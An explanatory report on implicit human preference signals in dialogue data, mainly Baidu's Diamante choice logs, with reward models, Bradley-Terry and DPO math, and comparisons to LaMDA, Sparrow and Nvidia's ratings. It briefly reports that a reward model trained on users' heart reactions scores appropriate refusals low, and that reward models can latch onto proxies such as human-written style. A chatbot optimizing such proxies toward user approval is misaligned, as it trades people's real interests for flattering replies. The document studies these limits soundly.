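# Implicit human preference signals in dialogue data and their use in aligning chatbots

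## What is an implicit preference signal?

An implicit preference signal is evidence of what people like that comes from something they do for another purpose. In work on chatbots, the term covers the actions of people who help build a conversational system, such as picking one suggested reply or rewriting another, and those of ordinary users, who complain, copy an answer, ask again or leave. Developers use these signals as training data, alongside or in place of explicit ratings. An explicit rating is a judgement that a person gives on request (a score, a ranking or a choice of the better of two replies) or through a control made for judging, such as a thumbs-up button. Ratings take effort, and most users never give any, whereas implicit signals arise from the conversation without extra work. Implicit signals are harder to interpret, though, because a person may have many reasons for an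 action besides liking the reply.

The expression "implicit preference in the data collection process" comes from *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which describes Diamante, a project in which the Chinese company Baidu collected small talk with the help of an existing chatbot. One of its sample conversations opens with a cat that sheds heavily in spring. Suppose the chatbot offers seven candidate replies at one point in this conversation, and the annotator continuing the dialogue picks the third, changes two words and moves on.

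The system can now store a choice log containing the conversation so far, the seven candidate replies, the annotator's choice (here, the third) and the final wording. Nobody asked the annotator whether the third reply was good, whether it was better than the fifth, or whether they had read the fifth. Lu and colleagues nevertheless infer an ordering from such turns, ranking the reply that the annotator selected or edited above the other candidates shown. The inference takes no extra work, and it is probably right more often than not. How far to trust it depends on why the annotator chose the third reply, which the log doesn't record.

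### How preferences enter a chatbot's training

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. PLATO-XL, the model behind Diamante, has 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from social media comments. Such a model writes coherently, but people find it dull to talk to. Lu and colleagues think this is because public comment threads differ from private conversation, and because the most likely reply, based on that text, isn't necessarily the one people prefer. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller and more suitable set of examples. In the simplest version, these examples are demonstrations, which are replies that a person wrote or approved, and the training raises the probability that the model assigns to each of them.

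A demonstration carries no information about what the reply was better than. A preference pair does: it consists of two replies to the same context, with a label for the preferred one. From many such pairs developers can train a reward model, a model that reads a context and a reply and returns a number predicting how much people will prefer that reply. The usual bridge between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, after two statisticians who published on paired comparisons in 1952:

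P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities.

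Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from known results. The developer adjusts the scores to make the observed winners probable, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded result. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B won, so less probable results change the scores more. Because the formula has no term for how a pair was obtained, it treats an annotator's careful verdict and a pair assembled from a choice log the same way. This makes implicit signals easy to use, but it also means their faults can enter the scores unnoticed.

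In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model stands in for human judges by scoring the chatbot's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Avoiding the reward model is part of DPO's appeal. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that reliable reward models are hard to train and that a poor one can do great damage to the chatbot that learns from it.

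DPO starts from a training objective that seeks the highest reward while a penalty of strength k holds the chatbot close to a reference model, usually the version from before preference training. The best chatbot under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/k), where r is the reply's reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to solve this relation for the reward. The reward equals k times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the chatbot to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the context. Two replies to the same context share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The resulting formula uses the chatbot's own probabilities in place of reward scores, and ordinary training can fit it to the pairs.

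### Where the line between implicit and explicit falls

An implicit preference signal is evidence of what a person prefers that comes from an act with some purpose other than judging the reply. Researchers could also define it by the wording of the feedback, the device that records it or whether anybody asked for it, but the person's purpose is the most useful criterion because it determines which other explanations need ruling out. Someone who has agreed to compare two replies may be careless or misunderstand the question, while someone who wants to finish a dialogue may take a reply because it is short, appears first or is easy to fix.

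Choosing a chatbot's reply can be an explicit or an implicit preference signal, depending on the purpose of the click. If a chatbot displays two answers and asks which is better, the click is an explicit pairwise rating. In Diamante, annotators click on a reply to continue the conversation, and their judgement is a by-product, so the signal is implicit. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because the instructions tell annotators to produce an appropriate reply, which requires some judgement. But the annotators judge whether a reply is suitable and don't rate the six that they leave. Lu and colleagues call the final reply an "explicit demonstration" and treat its rank above the rejected candidates as the implicit part.

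The heart emoji is harder to classify. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta on the hearts that users attach to a chatbot's messages. It calls these hearts implicit signals, in contrast to the more formal judgments of expert annotators who follow written guidelines. Yet adding a heart is deliberate, since a user has to press and hold a message and then select the emoji. By the criterion of purpose, a heart is an explicit rating, because the user gives it through a control for reacting to a reply. It is an imprecise rating, though, because users often add a heart partly to end a conversation warmly.

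A complaint such as "that's wrong" in a follow-up message (the user's next message after a reply) counts as an implicit preference signal, however blunt its wording, because its purpose is usually to get a better answer. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) instead classifies feedback by its wording. It calls such remarks explicit cues because the user refers directly to the quality of the answer, and it reserves "implicit" for cases such as a user who simply goes on to the next question. But it makes a similar point about purpose when it explains that complaints far outnumber thanks because correcting the model may help the user, while thanking it is less practical.

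Closing the chat window is clearly an implicit signal, but it is nearly useless on its own because people leave both when they have what they came for and when they have given up.

Other papers divide explicit from implicit signals in ways closer to this report's. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (Kelly and Teevan, 2003), a survey of work on search, describes implicit techniques as those that watch people's natural interactions with a system, and it leaves the act of rating out of its discussion. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) classes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as explicit, and edits, follow-up messages, copying, mouse movement and gaze as implicit. Two papers on "implicit feedback" may have no type of data in common, so anyone comparing results across this literature has to check which acts each paper counts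 as implicit.

### What people do, what they prefer and what is good for them

Even when the label is settled, an act may not match a preference. The choice log shows that the annotator chose the third reply, but their true preference might have been the fifth. Their true preference is the reply they would favour after reading all seven with care, uninfluenced by effort or layout. Kelly and Teevan warn that observable behaviour does not necessarily reflect a person's underlying intention. Their example is display time. A page can stay on the screen while nobody reads it, and a person can read a page closely without any interest in it.

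What people prefer can also differ from what is good for them. Han and colleagues found that their reward model, which predicts whether a reply will receive a heart, sometimes gives low scores to appropriate refusals, because users tend not to react warmly when a chatbot turns down a request. The model may be right about what those users like, so measuring preferences more accurately would not fix this kind of error, though it would help a great deal when an annotator never read the fifth reply. Han and colleagues claim to optimize only a practical proxy for users' real satisfaction.

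### Origins in search and recommendation

The idea is much older than chatbots. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, Oard and Kim (1998) asked whether implicit feedback could replace explicit ratings in recommending articles or products. They wanted a substitute because rating takes mental effort, so few people do it and the data stay sparse. They sorted user actions into examination (selecting an item, spending time on it, buying it), retention (saving, printing or deleting it) and reference (forwarding, replying, quoting, cutting and pasting). Several of these actions, especially copying, have clear counterparts in a chat window.

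Oard and Kim described two ways of using such acts. A system can first estimate the rating a person would have given and then predict future ratings, or it can first predict future behaviour and then estimate value from that behaviour. They knew of no full implementation of the second approach, but Meta's prediction of hearts looks much like one.

The most important method for interpreting choice logs comes from web search. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) argued that clicks support relative judgements of pages but not absolute ones. He cited an earlier test of three ranking methods that people judged clearly different in quality, although the average position of the clicked links was nearly the same for each (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04 over roughly 1,400 queries). People click on the most promising links they see, whether the selection is good or bad. Suppose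 a user reads from the top down and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. They passed over link 2 before choosing link 3, so link 3 probably looked better than link 2. By the same reasoning, link 7 probably looked better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. These clicks don't support any conclusion about link 1, about link 3 compared with link 7, or about the links below link 7.

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tested whether clicks reveal preferences by tracking students' eyes as they searched Google for answers to set questions. When the experimenters secretly reversed the order of the results, the average position of the clicked links moved down the page from 2.66 to 4.03, so the students were responding to content. They were also responding to position, since in the normal order they looked at the first two results about equally often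 but clicked far more on the first. The paper called clicks "informative but biased" and found relative preferences inferred from them reasonably accurate on average. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) extended the approach to runs of reworded queries, which resemble the rephrased requests that users now send to chatbots.

Joachims's rule is stricter than the one in Diamante. He compared a clicked link only with the skipped links above it, because the user might never have seen the ones below. Eye tracking later supported this, as students had looked at the link just below a click only about half the time. Lu and colleagues treated the annotator's final reply as preferred to every candidate shown. Seven short replies are easier to read than a page of search results, so the looser rule may be harmless, but it assumes that the annotator read them.

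### Human acts as choices about reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave the whole family of signals a common mathematical form. They wrote about robots that must learn what people want, and they distinguished information that people purposefully communicate from information that they "leak". In their account any act is a choice from a set of options. Each option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot, and the person picks approximately the option whose behaviour has the highest reward. The probability of choosing option c is

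P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β·r) over all the options)

where r is the reward of the corresponding behaviour and β measures how reliably the person picks the best. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. With two options and β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

A single choice from a long list is weak evidence that the chosen reply was the best one. Suppose an annotator sees seven candidate replies, one of which scores a point higher than the other six, which are tied. At β = 1 the annotator picks the best reply only 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess. The method therefore has to rely on many choices.

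The "implicit" in Jeon and colleagues' title has yet another meaning. It refers to the set of options a person chooses from, which often nobody writes down. Their clearest example is the off switch. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing and let it continue on its path, so they evidently preferred that the robot follow its path up to that moment and then stand still. Jeon and colleagues add that people also choose which kind of feedback to give, so someone who hits the switch has also decided against correcting the robot or talking to it.

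The analysis of switching off the robot does not carry over easily to closing a chat window. The switch stopped the robot partway through a task, but a chatbot's reply is already complete, so closing the window prevents nothing. It is also unclear whether the user would otherwise have rephrased the question, complained or carried on with a conversation that had run its course. Each guess about these options leads to a different conclusion about the reply. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst may get an unobserved set of options wrong, which makes the inference about reward less accurate.

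The parameter β accounts for random mistakes, but not for a consistent bias towards the top of a list, like the one among the students using Google. When better items also tend to be placed higher, as they are on a search page, a model fitted to the choices will attribute some of the effect of position to the text. Jeon and colleagues caution that a robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have specified by hand.

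## What does a log of annotator choices show that a rating does not?

To infer a preference from a choice, an analyst has to know what else the person could have chosen. A choice log lists the alternatives, but when a user closes a chat window, the analyst has to guess them. In Baidu's Diamante project, the list is short, and annotators can also write something better themselves, which a person comparing two finished answers cannot do.

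### How Diamante collects a conversation

The annotator first writes an opening line on any subject. The guidelines include suggested topics and examples, and the screen shows a few more topics, such as esports or Chinese pop music. PLATO-XL then generates replies by top-k sampling, which draws each next piece of text at random from the k most probable ones, so repeated runs give different replies. Seven appear in a list beside the conversation. In Lu and colleagues' interface, clicking a candidate copies it into the input box, where the annotator can submit it unchanged or edit it first.

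Under the instructions, the annotator can select a candidate reply and send it unchanged, revise the preferred candidate, or, if none is appropriate, rewrite, which means composing a new reply from scratch. The submitted reply joins the conversation, PLATO-XL generates candidates for the next line, and the annotator chooses among the same three options again, for at least seven rounds. One person therefore seems to supply both sides of the dialogue.

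In the sample turn that Lu and colleagues print from the conversation about the shedding cat, the owner has just written that the cat sometimes eats his own hairballs and that this is worrying. Two of the seven candidate replies say the speaker's cat does it too, one asks how old the cat is, one suggests cat grass, two suggest a hairball remedy, and the last warns of missing trace elements and recommends a vet. The annotator's reply recommends the remedy and adds that it isn't a big problem. It is a revision, because in the Chinese original it repeats most of one remedy candidate word for word, without the opening clause.

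The 147 annotators produced 6,838 conversations with 98,115 utterances, or about 14 per conversation. They selected 18% of the utterances, revised 41% and rewrote 41%. The conversations cover all 26 categories of Baidu's topic tagger. Society is the largest category, at 23%, and pets make up only 1%, so a conversation about a cat is unusual.

Baidu hired the annotators through a data annotation vendor. They had to pass an admission test, worked from detailed guidelines, and could ask questions in a shared online room while reviewers checked their work at intervals. Data experts then read every conversation and removed it if even one of them judged it ineligible. This review was strict, but the experts judged finished conversations, so an annotator who takes the first tolerable candidate without reading the rest can still produce a pleasant dialogue that passes every check. The controls are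 therefore much better evidence that the demonstrations are good than that annotators carefully compared the candidates and preferred each reply they submitted.

### What selecting, revising and rewriting imply

Seven candidates form 21 pairs. The three acts differ in how many of these pairs they show a preference for, and in what they suggest about the best candidate.

| Act | Share | Submitted reply ranks above | Pairs settled among the seven candidates | Apparent quality of the best candidate |
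|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 18% | the 6 others | 6 of 21 | usable as it stands |
| Revise | 41% | all 7 | 6 of 21, if the revised candidate beat the rest | worth repairing |
| Rewrite | 41% | all 7 | none | not worth repairing |

A selection is the simplest case. The chosen candidate ranks above six others, and the order of those six stays unknown.

When an annotator revises a candidate reply, the log supports two inferences. The annotator presumably preferred the revised text to all seven candidates, including the one they started from, because otherwise they would have had no reason to change it. They probably also preferred that starting candidate to the other six, since the instructions say to choose the preferred one and improve it. This second inference is weaker, because the easiest reply to repair is not always the best. In the hairball example, the two candidates that suggest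 a remedy recommend the same one, so starting from one of them is weak evidence that the annotator preferred it to the other.

Lu and colleagues use only the first inference. Their ranking counts the original version of an edited reply as a loser, just like the six candidates that the annotator ignored, even if the reply was good and the annotator changed only two words.

When an annotator writes a rewrite, the new text counts as preferred to all seven candidates, but the candidates aren't ranked against each other. One may have been rude and another merely dull, but the log records both the same way, so it would be a mistake to treat them as equally bad.

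Whether an annotator selects, revises or rewrites a response also indicates how good the candidates were, not just how they compare with each other. The clicks that Joachims studied support only relative judgements, but an annotator in Diamante can reject the whole list, since the instructions reserve rewriting for cases where no candidate is appropriate. The choice therefore works as a rough grade for the best of the seven candidates. By this grade, PLATO-XL produced a response that was usable unchanged in about one turn in five, and none of its seven candidates was worth keeping in two turns out of five. Developers get this assessment without any extra annotation, but it is only rough because a fast typist may rewrite where a slower colleague would revise.

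### How many comparisons the log contains

The opening line of each conversation had no candidates, so subtracting the 6,838 openings from the 98,115 utterances leaves 91,277 replies. If the published shares hold for all of these, 18% of the replies yield six preference pairs each and the other 82% yield seven, for a total of about 620,000 pairs. Counting each revised candidate as preferred to the six that the annotator passed over adds roughly 225,000. These figures are calculated from the published totals. Lu and colleagues give no such count, and their training procedure samples from the available pairs.

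The log's 620,000 pairs come from only 91,277 decisions, so the total makes the log look more informative than it is. If an annotator clicks carelessly, all six resulting pairs are suspect, whereas six separate comparisons would have given the annotator six chances to notice the better reply. A developer who feeds the pairs one by one into the Bradley-Terry formula treats them as independent evidence.

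One remedy is to treat the selection as a single choice from a set, using the formula that Jeon and colleagues applied to human acts in general. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did this for Sparrow, DeepMind's question-answering chatbot, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Their raters chose among several replies, and the reward model learned scores that made each choice probable given all the options shown. This method counts each decision once, but it can't recover how the rater would have ranked the rejected replies.

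The make-up of the pairs may matter more than their number. In about 84% of the 620,000 pairs, the preferred reply was written or edited by a person and the other is unedited machine output. A reward model could do well on such pairs by learning to recognize human writing. That skill would be of limited use in reranking, where the chatbot generates several replies and returns the one with the highest score, because the chatbot wrote all of them. Only the selections, about 99,000 pairs, compare one PLATO-XL reply with another.

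The unused inference from revisions therefore looks more valuable. Its 225,000 pairs would more than triple the number of comparisons between two machine-written replies. These pairs would be noisier than the selections, but they are closer to the comparisons that reranking requires.

### What explicit ratings record

The explicit ratings in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) show what the log leaves out. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons, which Nvidia released for training reward models. Each comparison consists of a conversation and two replies from different language models. Three to five people judge it independently on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They can also declare that neither response is valid, and they must justify their verdict in 10 to 50 words.

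Nvidia's judgements took a lot of labour to collect. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience in software engineering. After filtering, the collection contains about 121,000 judgements, three for each comparison, and none of this labour produced a new reply. In Diamante, every annotator action also adds a line to a dialogue that the developer wanted anyway. Lu and colleagues call their method efficient but give no timings. A fair comparison would be hard because the replies in Nvidia's collection average about 1,700 characters and often contain code, while Diamante consists of small talk in utterances with an average length of about 14.

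Diamante has a record for every reply in a conversation, so a developer can see how the candidates fared early and late. Wang and colleagues asked for a judgement only on the last reply of each conversation, but they could decide what people judged. They sampled real user requests by topic, complexity and language, and ended up with 8,857 comparisons about programming and 8,063 in languages other than English. A log collected in Diamante's way covers only the subjects that annotators chose to chat about.

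#### Strength and ties

A selection looks the same whether the annotator loved the reply or found it only slightly better than the others. In principle, the six-step scale separates these cases, but the same score from two groups of raters may not mean the same strength of preference. In the general, scientific and programming parts of Nvidia's collection, ratings cluster around "better" for one reply or the other, while in the multilingual part they cluster near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor that supplied annotators for the first three parts may have trained them, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgements than the vendor for the fourth. They also consider the possibility that the multilingual requests were easier, so the replies differed less.

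The scale has no middle point, so no single rater can record a tie. Ties arise when the raters disagree slightly. If one person finds the first reply slightly better and two find the second slightly better, the scores are −1, 1 and 1, and the average of 0.33 rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues publish these ties but leave them out when they train reward models. Diamante's log can't contain a tie. In the hairball example, one candidate says that the speaker's cat eats hairballs too, and another says the same after assuring the owner that it is okay. If the annotator had selected either one, the log would have ranked it above the other.

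In Nvidia's process, Wang and colleagues also discard any comparison in which even one rater marks both replies as invalid. Diamante keeps the nearest equivalent, the turns that an annotator rewrote, which make up two fifths of its data. A developer can learn the most about the model's weaknesses from these turns, and each one includes a reply that a person considered good enough to send.

#### Reasons

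Nvidia's collection includes written justifications, so a developer can see whether a reply lost because it was wrong, long-winded or in the wrong language. Diamante's log shows which reply an annotator selected but not why. For example, the owner's worry in the hairball conversation might lead one annotator to prefer reassurance and another to prefer the advice to see a vet. Revisions are more informative, since the added words hint at what the candidate lacked.

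#### Repeated judgements of the same replies

The log's biggest gap is that only one person makes each choice. When several people judge the same two replies, a developer can estimate how much of a verdict comes from the replies and how much from the judge. In Diamante, each set of candidates belongs to one point in one conversation, and only one annotator sees it, so a developer can't tell a preference that nearly everybody shares from a personal quirk. Showing the stored candidates to more people would fix this, but those people would be giving explicit ratings.

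Agreement among Sparrow's raters suggests how large the uncertainty might be. They chose the best of three replies, after a tutorial and comprehension checks on which they had to score at least 75%. Glaese and colleagues found that raters agreed on the preferred reply only 67% of the time, excluding ties, compared with about 33% for random picking. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.44. These numbers don't carry over directly to Diamante, which has more candidates, all from a single model. But if people trying to pick the best of three replies disagree this often, one annotator's choice among seven probably doesn't reliably predict what others would have chosen.

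Data can still be useful when annotators often disagree. Glaese and colleagues point out that earlier projects had trained better models on labels with little agreement, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out over many examples. But if a log has only one judgement per turn, nobody can measure the disagreement or find the turns where it is worst.

Nvidia's collection reports far higher agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.890 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this is partly a result of selection. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that lie closest together, and they drop the comparison if even those three differ by more than two points. Suppose five people give −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2, so the published score favors the second reply even though two of the five raters preferred the first.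 Wang and colleagues name this filtering as one cause of the high figure, alongside strict recruitment and quality control. They justify dropping the widest disagreements by saying that such tasks are too subjective or that raters missed something important. The first reason is debatable for a preference dataset, since a chatbot for many users may have to cope with exactly this kind of subjective disagreement.

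Lu and colleagues used both logged choices and ratings to test whether their chatbot had improved. On logged turns held out of training, they measured how highly the model ranked the annotator's reply against the seven displayed candidates. They also paid crowd workers to score the quality of new replies and whole conversations from 0 to 2, with three people scoring each item and a majority vote deciding the result. The workers agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several raters) between 0.42 and 0.47. These explicit scores are an important check because a chatbot trained on the log has an advantage in any test drawn from that log.

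### Using choices to compare chatbots

Other researchers have also used choices to evaluate chatbots. *GLM-Dialog* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a Chinese chatbot that looks up information on the internet, along with a tool for comparing it with other chatbots. A person types a message, and every chatbot on the platform answers. The tool hides the chatbots' names and shuffles the order of their answers. The person picks one answer to continue from, and the tool adds it to a conversation history that all the chatbots share. The chatbot whose answers people pick most often ranks highest.

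Zhang and colleagues hired 20 annotators, who made 10,000 selections among six models. The researchers counted only conversations of more than five turns. They argue that picking a reply is simpler than scoring it on many dimensions, and that talking to all the chatbots at once removes differences between conversations that would otherwise distort the comparison. Shuffling also prevents any chatbot from benefiting from a favourable position on the screen, a precaution that clicks on search results lack. Ranking six chatbots requires only totals, so careless clicks do less damage than if each one became a training example.

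GLM-Dialog received the most selections. Zhang and colleagues also collected explicit scores for the same six models but report no correlation between the scores and the selections, so it is hard to tell how well the two agree. They had people chat with each model from 150 fixed opening lines, and three other annotators scored the conversations. GLM-Dialog led in engagingness, scoring 1.440 in casual conversations against 1.392 for the runner-up, a Baidu model called PLATO-2. In the same conversations, PLATO-2 scored higher for coherence (1.725 against 1.660) and made fewer unsupported claims. GLM-Dialog ranks first overall on both selections and explicit scores, but a shared first place is weak evidence that one measure can replace the other.

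The explicit scores also don't yield a single ranking for the selections to match. PLATO-2 ranks second for engagingness in casual conversations, but GLM10B, the general language model from which Zhang and colleagues built GLM-Dialog, ranks second in conversations that call for factual knowledge. A count of selections merges the separately scored qualities according to how much the annotators care about each. This makes it easy to pick a winner, but it doesn't show a developer that the winner invents more facts than a competitor.

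The chatbots also share a conversation history, so each has to continue from earlier replies that came mostly from other chatbots. The most popular chatbot more often follows its own replies, which could give it an advantage because its next reply is more likely to fit the style and claims of the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues claim that their method reduces annotation bias, but they don't test this effect.

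### The same click under two instructions

Sparrow's raters did almost the same thing as the people using Zhang and colleagues' tool. They saw an unfinished dialogue with several possible continuations and picked one, which then became part of the dialogue. A model wrote the candidates for both the user's lines and the chatbot's, so the raters wrote nothing themselves. The main difference is that Glaese and colleagues asked for the best reply, which makes the click an explicit rating, while Zhang and colleagues let people choose whichever reply they wanted to continue with and treated the choice as an implicit judgment.

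The label "implicit" is only partly right if it depends on the annotators' purpose. They did choose responses in order to continue the conversation, but Zhang and colleagues had hired them to use an evaluation tool, and the platform has a button that opens a ranking of the chatbots. Anyone who presses it can see that selections count as votes. Diamante's annotators are a clearer case of implicit preference because they were not choosing between competing chatbots.

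The request could matter because the best reply is sometimes not the most useful one for continuing the conversation. A complete, correct answer may leave the annotator with nothing to say, while a slightly worse one that ends with a question gives them an easy next line. That may be a fair reason to prefer the second reply in small talk, but it would be a bad reason in a conversation about medication.

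The procedures also differ in what annotators must or can do besides choosing a reply. When Sparrow's replies could draw on web searches, raters had to say whether each one was plausible and whether the quoted evidence supported it or, if no evidence was quoted, whether evidence could have supported it. They could hardly do this without looking at each reply, so Glaese and colleagues have some assurance that raters read the losing replies. A log like Diamante's gives no such assurance. Sparrow's raters could also mark all the replies as poor, much as Diamante's annotators could rewrite a reply. Zhang and colleagues' annotators could only pick one of the six replies or close the conversation, so in some of their 10,000 selections the annotator was probably choosing the least bad reply.

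None of the three projects asked one group of people to pick "the best reply" and a comparable group to pick "the reply I want to go on with" from the same candidates. It is therefore unknown how much their choices would differ. Testing this would take little work, since the candidates and the annotation page already exist and only one sentence of the instructions has to change.

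## How are annotators' choices used to train a chatbot, and how much do they help?

Lu and colleagues use each turn of Diamante's choice log twice. The chatbot is trained to imitate the annotator's final reply, and a reward model is trained on the assumption that this reply ranks above the displayed candidates. PLATO-XL serves as both models. It still generates text, and an extra layer converts its output for a context and a reply into a single score. Lu and colleagues call this generation-evaluation joint training because the network learns to write and score replies in the same run.

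### The joint training objective

Each training example contains a context c and three replies:

- H, the final reply that the annotator selected, revised or rewrote
- M, one of the candidate replies that the annotator saw at that turn
- R, a reply drawn at random from the dataset

The first part of the objective is the imitation loss:

imitation loss = −log p(H | c)

Here p(H | c) is the probability that the chatbot assigns to the annotator's whole reply, so the loss falls as the chatbot becomes more likely to produce that reply. The loss does not depend on the candidates, so a reply that the annotator wrote from scratch counts the same as one accepted with a click.

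The second part assumes that H is better than M and that M is better than R. Lu and colleagues base the first step on what the annotator did. For the random reply they claim only that the other two beat it "in most cases", which seems safe, since a remark about hot pot rarely answers a question about a cat. The network gives each reply a score s, and each of the three possible pairs goes through the Bradley-Terry formula:

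preference loss = −(1/3) × [log σ(s(H) − s(M)) + log σ(s(H) − s(R)) + log σ(s(M) − s(R))]

Suppose the network scores three replies to the owner of the cat with hairballs. The annotator's advice gets 2, a displayed candidate gets 1 and a random remark gets −1. The middle column below gives the penalty for each pair, and the right-hand column gives the penalties if the network swaps the first two scores.

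| Assumed winner and loser | Scores 2, 1, −1 | Scores 1, 2, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| H over M | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| H over R | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| M over R | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Average (the preference loss) | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The swap triples the loss, and the whole increase comes from the pair that contradicts the annotator's choice. A network that gave every reply the same score would have a loss of 0.69.

The full objective is the sum of the two parts:

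total loss = imitation loss + preference loss

Lu and colleagues give both parts equal weight and report no trials with other weights. As written, the imitation loss grows with the length of the reply, so it will usually be the larger of the two.

Training runs through the data five times and draws a new M and a new R each time, so an annotator's reply is compared with at most five of its seven alternatives. If the annotator selected a candidate unchanged, the M drawn can be identical to the annotator's reply. Lu and colleagues then draw again, because a reply can't be ranked above an identical one.

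When someone talks to the finished chatbot, it generates 20 replies by top-k sampling, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Generating 20 replies takes more computation than generating one. Scoring them adds a negligible amount, as Lu and colleagues note, because the network has already processed the context and the reply and needs only one more step.

### LaMDA's discriminator

Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, also scored its own replies before it answered, but it learned to do so from explicit ratings. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model while others judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Five people judged each reply, and a quality counted as present if at least three said yes. A further 8,000 conversations, some of them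 deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, supplied safety labels.

From these labels the model learned to act as a discriminator, which predicts the rating that a reply would get. As in Diamante, the discriminator shares a network with the generator. Each training example is a line of text containing the context, the reply, the name of a quality and the rating, and the model learns to predict the rating at the end. In use, the system first discards replies whose predicted safety is too low. It ranks the rest by this sum:

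3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I love Eurovision". The reply "Me too" makes sense but would fit almost any statement. If its three probabilities were 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, its weighted total would be 3.0. A reply that mentions the songs might get 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, for a weighted total of 3.7, and would be chosen even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

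Thoppilan and colleagues also used the discriminators to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training collection down to 800,000 good ones, and then trained the generator on those.

Lu and colleagues claim three advantages for their method. They train the generator and the scorer together because a network can lose earlier skills when it learns one task after another. They avoid paying for detailed labels, on which raters often disagree. And they cite earlier alignment research in which learning from rankings worked better than learning from yes-or-no labels. These arguments are plausible, but their experiments don't test them because they didn't run LaMDA's procedure on comparable data.

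This comparison leaves out an advantage of LaMDA's labels. Crowdworkers rated replies the model generated, and the discriminator later ranks replies from the same source. In contrast, people wrote all or part of most of the replies that Diamante's scorer learns to prefer.

### The same pairs with DPO

A developer with Diamante's log could now train on the pairs with DPO, without a scorer. They would first fine-tune PLATO-XL on the annotators' final replies, which is how *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends building a reference model when the fine-tuned model that produced the pairs isn't available. This step is the same as training on Diamante's imitation loss alone.

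In the second step, DPO would raise the chatbot's probability of writing H and lower its probability of writing M. The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the chatbot's current ordering is. The pair gets a weight of 0.73 if the chatbot's implied reward for M is one point higher than for H, and 0.27 if it is one point lower. The inventors of DPO found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

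The preference data would then change what the chatbot writes, and the chatbot could write one reply instead of choosing among 20. Diamante's random replies would be awkward to include, though. A scorer can learn that M is better than R without harm because it only ranks them, but under DPO the same pair would raise the probability of M, which the annotator had passed over. Training only on the pairs of H and M would make more sense.

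It is unknown how DPO would compare with joint training on this log. Lu and colleagues published their preprint the year before DPO appeared, and they did not add the comparison to their 2023 version.

### What the experiments found

Lu and colleagues first tested two versions of the chatbot on conversations held out of training. Each version ranked the annotator's reply against the seven displayed candidates. The jointly trained version ranked replies by its preference score and put the annotator's reply first 54.4% of the time. The version trained only to imitate the demonstrations had no scorer, so it ranked replies by the probability it assigned them. It put the annotator's reply first 11.2% of the time. A random ordering of the eight replies would do so about 12.5% of the time.

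Ranking by probability was thus slightly worse than chance. The imitation-only version's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right reply) was also below chance, at 0.295 compared with about 0.34 for a random order of eight. This is probably because PLATO-XL had generated the other seven candidates, so a chatbot built from PLATO-XL assigns them a higher probability than something a person typed. The 11.2% is therefore a very easy baseline for the scorer to beat, since the scorer had trained on the same kind of list.

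Self-chat is the more informative test. Lu and colleagues gave each version 50 opening lines and let it play both speakers for five rounds. Crowdworkers rated the conversations from 0 to 2. They gave each conversation one rating for engagingness, based on whether they would want a long talk with this speaker.

| Version of PLATO-XL | Coherence | Informativeness | Safety | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
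| Before Diamante | 1.788 | 1.624 | 1.788 | 1.240 |
| Demonstrations only | 1.912 | 1.820 | 1.908 | 1.600 |
| Joint training | 1.948 | 1.920 | 1.988 | 1.860 |

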